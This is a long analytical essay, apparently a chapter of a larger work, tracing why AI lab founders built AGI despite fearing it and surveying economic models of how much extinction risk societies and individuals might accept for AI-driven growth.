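Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI, according to Salon (2024). Legg thought the goal was dangerous. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that he discussed the danger in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started.

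Some of DeepMind's first money came from people close to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, the company's first investor, donated to the institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025). Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype. In August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that he feared AI superior to humans would wipe them out, and that he had no doubt someone would build it soon, according to the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

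Fear did not stop Legg or Tallinn from getting involved in DeepMind, but it may not have been why they got involved. The clearest sign that DeepMind's founders thought insiders could make AI safer is that when Google bought the company for $400 million in 2014, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board. Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders cannot tell what the promise achieved.

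### OpenAI's emails

The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first.

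Musk told the court in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). He was suing OpenAI at the time, so emails from the company's early years are better evidence of his motives, and they do show a fear of Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". The following year Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, told him that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk's proposed company structure would let Musk create one himself.

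OpenAI's founders feared both an accident and a rival's success. In the 2013 race model, these fears have opposite effects on how cautious teams are. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the model's terms, he wanted enmity to stay below 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

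Altman proposed safeguards from the start. His November 2015 plan, which OpenAI has also published, required board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Another exhibit, listed by The Verge, describes a separate safety board as a "second key" for dangerous releases.

Competition with DeepMind affected OpenAI's spending immediately. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counteroffers. The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. By July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase the number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He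 thought this would take far more money. In January 2018 Musk concluded that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he left the board the next month. By March, Altman was working on a way for companies to invest in OpenAI and earn up to 50 times their money.

The founders also knew that their work might help others. An unnamed correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that publishing AI openly could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now because it attracted recruits. In July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its research. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at greater scale.

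### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they were afraid because nobody knew how to make very powerful AI behave reliably, and competition might lead companies or countries to deploy it anyway. They wanted to do safety research on the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods did not work on small models. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems.

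Musk's route to xAI was less direct. In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. When he presented the company in July, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. At the trial, OpenAI's side offered a simpler explanation. Its lawyer told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle, and Altman attributed his behaviour to jealousy, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

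| Company | Started | Early landmark | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Program that learned Atari games from the screen, December 2013 | About 3 years |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, a large language model, May 2020 | 4.5 years |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | First version of Claude, spring 2022 | Just over 1 year |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | 8 months |

Some of these landmarks are more impressive than others. When Grok appeared, it was well behind GPT-4. But later companies needed less time because their staff already knew what worked. Anthropic says its founding team had led the effort to train GPT-3.

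Each new company also became a reason to found the next one. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and former members of OpenAI started both Anthropic and xAI. The Verge (2024) describes OpenAI as having become the kind of giant that Altman and Musk had feared.

### What the case for joining requires

The founders reasoned that someone would build AI anyway, that they themselves were more careful than the others, and that their joining would therefore lower the risk. In a later text, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" on this reasoning.

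Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, but a founder also needs to know whether joining will make it arrive earlier. Even if AI is inevitable, it could come five years sooner because more people are building it. A new company can speed this up by raising money, training researchers, publishing its methods, showing investors what is possible and frightening its rivals into spending more.

The second step has to be true when the company deploys its most dangerous system, which may be many years after the founders made their promises. It also matters only if the company has a real chance of finishing first or of influencing whoever does, so even a careful company has a reason to keep up.

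Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose that existing developers would run a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, that a new company would run a 20 per cent risk, and that it has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If joining changes nothing else, the total risk falls to

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 30 = 27.5 per cent.

Suppose that joining also makes AI arrive sooner, and that risk falls with time as on Tan's curve. Losing a period Δ of safety research multiplies every risk by e^(*λ*Δ), where *λ* is again the rate at which researchers learn to make AI safe. The benefit disappears when e^(*λ*Δ) reaches 30/27.5. Beyond that point the new company does more harm than good, which happens once it brings AI forward by about two months if *λ* is 0.5 per year, or about ten months if *λ* is 0.1.

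This calculation does not depend on the size of the feared catastrophe. A founder who cares only about the total risk should reach the same answer whether the possible loss is a thousand lives or all of humanity, although a larger loss makes a wrong answer worse.

### What a place at the frontier buys

The case for joining is stronger if a careful company also makes its rivals safer. If the company in the example cut its rivals' risk from 30 to 26 per cent through its research and conduct, the total risk would fall to 24.5 per cent. At a *λ* of 0.5, the company could then bring AI forward by almost five months before doing net harm.

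The best evidence that safety research spreads is probably a 2017 paper on training AI from human judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at rival companies worked on the method together, including Legg at DeepMind and Amodei, then at OpenAI. Much of the industry later used it to make language models more helpful and less offensive, which also helped turn them into products that people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay a debate over whether this work "really" was safety research, and says that it was. Even if so, the work could also have hastened the race.

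Anthropic's handling of its first model is evidence of restraint. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and so for several months avoided starting a commercial race that it might have led. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay ended after a rival had released its own chatbot, which also shows the limit of what one company can do by holding back.

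Evidence about norms is weaker. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any careful project that came close to building AGI before it did, but it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to publish commitments to build more capable models only if it could meet safety standards, and other developers later adopted similar policies.

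Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic*, finds the company's essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who would all gain from going faster. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Other labs do not have to use a safety method because it has been published, and they are most likely to adopt the methods that improve their products.

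### The neglected option of slowing down

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who feared AI had considered building a godlike machine to save the world more seriously than they had considered slowing anyone down. She thought delay was probably worth trying, though she was not sure that any particular method would work. She also criticised the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Altman's email fits this description because he went straight from claiming that AI could not be stopped to the advantages of building it.

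Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries restrict human cloning and genetic modification without an agreement among them, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These examples show that people don't always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence of how long restraint would last for AI, which promises quicker profits and more military power than cloning.

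She also questioned whether a frightened developer should hurry even if its rival is already racing. In one of her examples, unsafe AI carries a 7 per cent chance of doom and a 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer can race, with an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety and certainly lose. Half of its safety work would benefit the rival, which has a 5 per cent chance of misusing a safe AI. Suppose, for simplicity, that all bad outcomes count equally and that half the safety work gives the rival's AI a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Racing then leads to a bad outcome 14 per cent of the time. Working on safety leads to one

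0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.5 per cent

of the time, so the developer should let the rival win. If none of the safety work reached the rival, this advantage would disappear. The claim that safety research spreads, which Anthropic uses to defend its place at the frontier, is therefore also an argument for doing the research without racing.

Grace discussed the objections that criticism and regulation would mostly slow the friendliest and most careful companies, and that they would turn AI researchers against people who worked on safety. AI researchers and safety workers were close. In a 2022 essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Scott Alexander compared them to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. Grace's reply to the second objection was that many AI researchers were worried too, and that asking them not to endanger the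 world was hardly a betrayal.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race can be harmful even if there is no race. People who believe they are racing have a reason to neglect safety, dismiss ethical objections and distrust the other side, which may start the race they feared. For example, Musk thought in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and advised in an email that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In a coordination game, following that advice can cause a race that neither side wants, although it is sensible for an ordinary business.

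### Warnings as advertising

Landau-Taylor argues that people who warned that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired entrepreneurs to build it, then supplied them with money and recruits. Altman partly agreed in a 2023 tweet quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, saying that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman was responding to a critic and may have enjoyed the irony, but he knew first-hand what had interested his colleagues.

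On this account, the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising. Other critics think companies use them deliberately. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the industry leaders' statement on extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, AlgorithmWatch says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events suggests, but does not show, that the warnings caused the change. Still other critics accuse companies of almost the opposite, talking of catastrophe to obtain strict rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

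The founders discussed the danger in private emails before they had anything to sell, which is evidence that they did not invent it for the public. The emails also show them making use of it. Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and Altman expected it to help counter DeepMind's offers to his staff. In June 2015 Altman planned to release a letter in favour of regulation only after the new lab was under way.

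A later email shows him trying to keep competitors out. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that releasing a free model about as capable as GPT-3 would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding, according to an exhibit quoted by Willison (2026). In most versions of the 2013 model, having fewer competitors makes the race safer. It also means more profit for the remaining companies, so a founder who wants fewer competitors could be motivated by either fear or greed.

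### The German bomb

The fear that someone worse would build a dangerous technology first had already led to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a nuclear bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible and hinting that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year before. But in 1942, just as the American project was expanding, the German army decided that it could not build a bomb in time for the war.

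In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler, left by the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because leaving might have damaged their careers.

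The Manhattan Project scientists had a good reason to start, which was the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but they had not agreed on when they would stop. By the time that reason disappeared, the project had factories, a large staff and a new enemy. The founders of AI companies face a similar difficulty in stopping, although their rivals turned out to be real, while Germany was never close to building a bomb.

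### What might have happened otherwise

Nobody can say how AI would have developed if these founders had not started their companies. Several important advances did not depend on those companies. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers, including Sutskever, made the breakthrough in image recognition that revived neural networks. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google also had far more computing power than OpenAI. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that one Google research group had about 100,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had 600.

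OpenAI, not Google, trained GPT-3 and released ChatGPT. A company with the ideas and the chips may wait for years if nobody threatens its business, so OpenAI's founders could have sped up AI development even if others would have invented most of the same things. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly. It might also have reached the same point with fewer employees who cared about safety.

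In the more favourable example above, where the new company also makes its rivals safer, bringing AI forward by a year is acceptable if *λ* is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little implies that *λ* was low in the early years, so losing one of those years would have reduced safety only slightly. Someone who thinks those years could have produced better theory or better laws has more reason to regret the founders' decision.

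## How much risk a society or a person would accept for growth, 2008–2026

The founders argued for joining by comparing one risk of catastrophe with another, without counting how much AI would be worth if it went well. Economists started with the benefits, and their first models of a singularity described how fast the economy might grow but included no catastrophe.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson treated the singularity as the next in a series of sudden jumps in growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, and the world economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth in each era was between 60 and 250 times as fast as in the one before, so Hanson thought the economy might next double every week to a month, although his own factors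 give three weeks to three months. Machines that could do most mental work would cause this jump, because owners can copy a machine much faster than parents can raise a worker. Hanson thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, and he did not account for that possibility in his growth forecast.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built and tested a formal model. His key question was how easily computers and information can replace other inputs, such as labour. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the labour force stays constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year. If firms can replace labour easily enough, the owners of capital receive a growing share of all income, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation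 is constant. Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity, and the data contradicted four of them. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data predate modern language models.

As late as 2022, Naudé's *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* listed existential risk from AI among the topics economists had neglected. Naudé called the risk science fiction but still thought economists should study it.

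### Jones's trade-off

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put growth and extinction into the same calculation. A social planner decides how long to use an AI that raises consumption by *g* = 10 per cent a year but has a *δ* = 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. The first year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings a gain of 10 per cent. As people become richer they have more to lose, and the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10.

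How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. The value *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. When *γ* is 2, *v* is 7 times consumption, minus 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent.

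| *γ* | Growth in consumption | Years of using the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the AI's yearly risk of causing extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, and a planner with logarithmic utility never starts using it. At 1 per cent, the same planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. Jones invented both risk figures for illustration, and experts' estimates easily span that range.

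People who agree about the danger can also differ in how much risk they would accept because they have different incomes. When *γ* is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a total risk of about 11 per cent, while someone with twice the average would accept none. This makes it puzzling that rich founders are taking the risk. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones suggested that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which in his model means a low *γ*.

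In Jones's second model, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The next table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for different benefits.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
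| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is above 1, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is only slightly better than rapid growth. The satisfaction from living longer has no such limit. If AI doubled everyone's life from 100 years to 200, a planner who simply added up years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

Giving more weight to the future can make Jones's planner either more cautious or less cautious. When *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges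 that many people would consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious.

The planner must also accept or refuse the AI as it is, although Jones notes that waiting might make it safer. Tom Houlden added the option of a pause to the model in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he corrected a coding error and found that a pause was best in some cases where his original results had not shown this.

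### What to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a 0.3 per cent risk of death. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

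That sum is too high for a budget because spending may not remove the whole risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

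| Change to the main example | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP achieves a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

Greater fear increases safety spending here, though less than proportionally. If the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, the best policy is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

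Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of safety spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, or about $6,900 a year per American, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. His stronger point is that large safety budgets can make sense even for people who care only about their own lives.

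### Why faster growth might be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question whether slowing technology makes humanity safer. They distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Nuclear weapons create a state risk because they could destroy civilisation in any year that countries have them. An experiment that might release a deadly new virus creates a transition risk.

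Consider a stage of technology that lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 25 years, but the effect on total risk depends on where the danger comes from:

| Source of danger | Risk at normal speed | Risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| The level of technology | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Each new experiment, regardless of timing | 9.5% | 9.5% |
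| New experiments, which are more dangerous close together | 9.5% | 18.1% |

In the last row, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years. Stopping progress would prevent any further transition risk, but would leave humanity exposed to the state risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

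Their second argument is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If *γ* is above 1, a planner at first accepts new dangers in return for higher consumption, then spends more and more on reducing them. The yearly risk rises and later falls towards zero, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds, in its account of Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, that faster growth can be worthwhile even if it raises the yearly risk for a while, because humanity spends fewer years in danger.

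In the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

This argument is compatible with the lone developer's reason for waiting, although the two seem to conflict. The developer holds back one dangerous technology while safety research continues, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every technology together, including those that protect people. They also give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, however fast dangerous technology grows. The yearly risk is (1 + *t*)^*k*/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time in years and a larger *k* means faster growth in dangerous technology. Humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever if *k* is 0.5, but no chance if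 *k* is 1.5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about wealth also requires a government that responds well to danger. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version assumed consumption causes the risk, when new technology seems the more likely cause. The later model makes risk depend on technology. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a problem that is harder to fix: countries may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn that an AI's values may become fixed before people realise that higher consumption increases the danger, so society may underestimate the risk and fail to act. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their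 conclusion. A race in which developers ignore most of the possible loss could be such a failure.

When policy does respond well, it can make faster progress safer even in terms of transition risk, because people take more precautions when several dangerous experiments happen at once. But the model assumes that one precaution can cover all the experiments at no extra cost. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

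In a 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, even if experiments are more dangerous when they are run close together. This is a case against stopping all technological progress permanently, but not against delaying a particular AI system for a few years.

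### Waiting to learn about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, society can learn about a technology's dangers over time, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

Suppose a technology would bring a gain of 10 this year but has a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent damage of 100. Adopting it now would bring an average loss of 10. If a year of research would reveal whether it is harmful, society should wait and adopt it only if it is safe. If society could reverse the damage at a cost of 20, adopting now would bring an average gain of 6, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

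Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity. An irreversible mistake then does more damage each year, while the immediate gain from adopting early stays the same. This does not directly contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because here the risky technology improves faster but the things that might protect people from it do not. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

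Gans (2024) points out that people may learn about some harms only by using AI. In that case they would learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can reveal problems sooner, especially if society can reverse its decision. This argument applies better to harms such as biased hiring decisions than to extinction, which nobody could reverse or learn from. It could still be a reason to release weaker systems early if their failures resemble those of more dangerous ones.

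How long society has to learn also depends on how much a cut in research delays AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for this delay, which can be short when resources are growing quickly. If research resources grow almost threefold each year and progress is proportional to them, halving the share that goes into developing AI delays a milestone three years away by about eight months. If resources did not grow, the same cut would delay it by three years.

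### When danger makes people impatient

In all these models, a planner decides for society. For an individual, the danger that makes safety more valuable also makes saving for the future less worthwhile. Expecting extinction can therefore make people more impatient, which gives them less reason to pay for safety.

A simple calculation shows how impatience can outweigh fear of extinction. If a person discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, *h*, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + *h*) years of life today, leaving aside other causes of death. The last column shows the benefit of permanently reducing the risk by a tenth.

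| Yearly risk *h* | Value of the future, in years | Gain from reducing the risk by a tenth, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.5 |

When a risk recurs every year, greater danger makes safety more valuable until the yearly risk roughly equals the discount rate. Beyond that point it makes safety less valuable, because someone who expects to die soon anyway gains little from a slightly better chance of survival. In Jones's model of safety spending, greater danger never justifies spending less, because people face the risk only once and the survivors are safe afterwards. Fear may therefore lead people to spend on safety or to give up, depending partly on whether they think the danger will pass.

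### The deaths that delay would cause

The prospect of dying from ordinary causes can also make people impatient for superintelligence. In a 2026 paper on the best time to build it, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

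If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, people could live about 1,400 years on average. A person with 40 years left would then live longer on average by accepting any risk of catastrophe below 97 per cent. This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If people can wait, they have to compare the lives lost during a delay with the risk that the delay removes.

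About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. On Tan's curve, where *λ* is again the rate at which researchers learn to make AI safe, the greatest number of people now alive would survive if deployment came when the remaining risk had fallen to

0.0075/(*λ* + 0.0075).

This is the lone developer's formula with the death rate in place of the discount rate and no extra loss from disaster. If *λ* is 0.5 and the starting risk is 20 per cent, deployment should wait about five years, until the risk is about 1.5 per cent. If *λ* is 0.1, it should wait about ten years, until the risk is 7 per cent. If *λ* is below 0.03, deployment should be immediate, because more people would die during a delay than the extra safety would save.

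Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In his analysis, the risk of catastrophe a person would accept depends on their own chance of dying. When *λ* is 0.5, someone with a constant 10 per cent yearly chance of dying would deploy at a risk of about 17 per cent, while someone with a 0.07 per cent chance would wait until the risk fell to about 0.14 per cent. The argument also depends on superintelligence making lives much longer. Anyone who counts future generations has a strong reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, whereas a delay of a few years would do them little harm.

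### Savers and interest rates

People also reveal their expectations by how much they save. Miller's comparison of a stock with a bond leaves out the choice to spend the money now. A saver with logarithmic utility who does not plan to leave an inheritance spends a share of wealth each year equal to the discount rate plus the yearly risk of death. With $1 million and a discount rate of 2 per cent, such a saver would spend $20,000 a year if there were no risk of death, and $70,000 if they expected a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction.

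If many people did this, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. In the standard model, leaving out uncertainty about growth, the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*,

where *ρ* (rho) is the ordinary discount rate, *h* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. Growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *γ* at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8 per cent. If people instead expect safe AI to bring growth of 30 per cent, it rises to 31 per cent.

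Higher interest rates could slow AI development even if every investor ignored their own effect on the danger. A project that costs 100 and pays 300 in ten years is worth 223 today at an interest rate of 3 per cent and 139 at 8 per cent. If the yearly risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the interest rate would be 13 per cent and the project would be worth 88, less than it costs, so nobody would fund it. The same rate would also discourage harmless projects and safety research that takes years to produce results.

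In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this relationship to test what investors expected from AI. Expecting either a catastrophe or an economic boom should raise long-term interest rates, yet at the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at little more than 1.5 per cent above inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. In a later paper, they compared countries over time and found that long-term interest rates after inflation tended to be higher when people expected faster growth.

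This is good evidence that investors did not expect an imminent boom or near-certain doom, but weak evidence about smaller risks. An extinction risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to about 14 per cent over 30 years, yet raises the interest rate by only half a percentage point, which other changes in the economy could easily hide. Fear of AI can also lower interest rates, because people who expect to survive but lose their jobs have a reason to save more.

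Investors who expect an AI catastrophe also have little reason to push interest rates toward their own forecast. They can bet that rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to spend the money. They could instead borrow and spend now, but banks limit lending to people who do not plan to repay. Interest rates may therefore mostly reflect the views of wealthy investors who have never considered the risk.

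Some older evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe affects saving. In 1986, the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of nuclear war, was closer to midnight. The clock's hands moved only occasionally, so something else may have caused the pattern.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a more direct test by studying US bond markets around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors expected slower growth or thought extinction and extreme abundance had become less likely. There were only a few releases, so other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have responded to the releases by spending their savings in expectation of extinction.

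## Rival states: when a larger catastrophe fails to deter, 2024–2026

A government can do more about AI than a saver or a small shareholder, but it may fear its rivals as much as the technology. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that the United States had to develop superintelligence before China did. He also co-wrote the model in which faster growth can make humanity safer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

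*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, national security depends on who controls it, and a rival is racing or soon will be. None of these implies that AGI is safe, so a government can accept all four and still expect a catastrophe.

### Why racing might defeat itself

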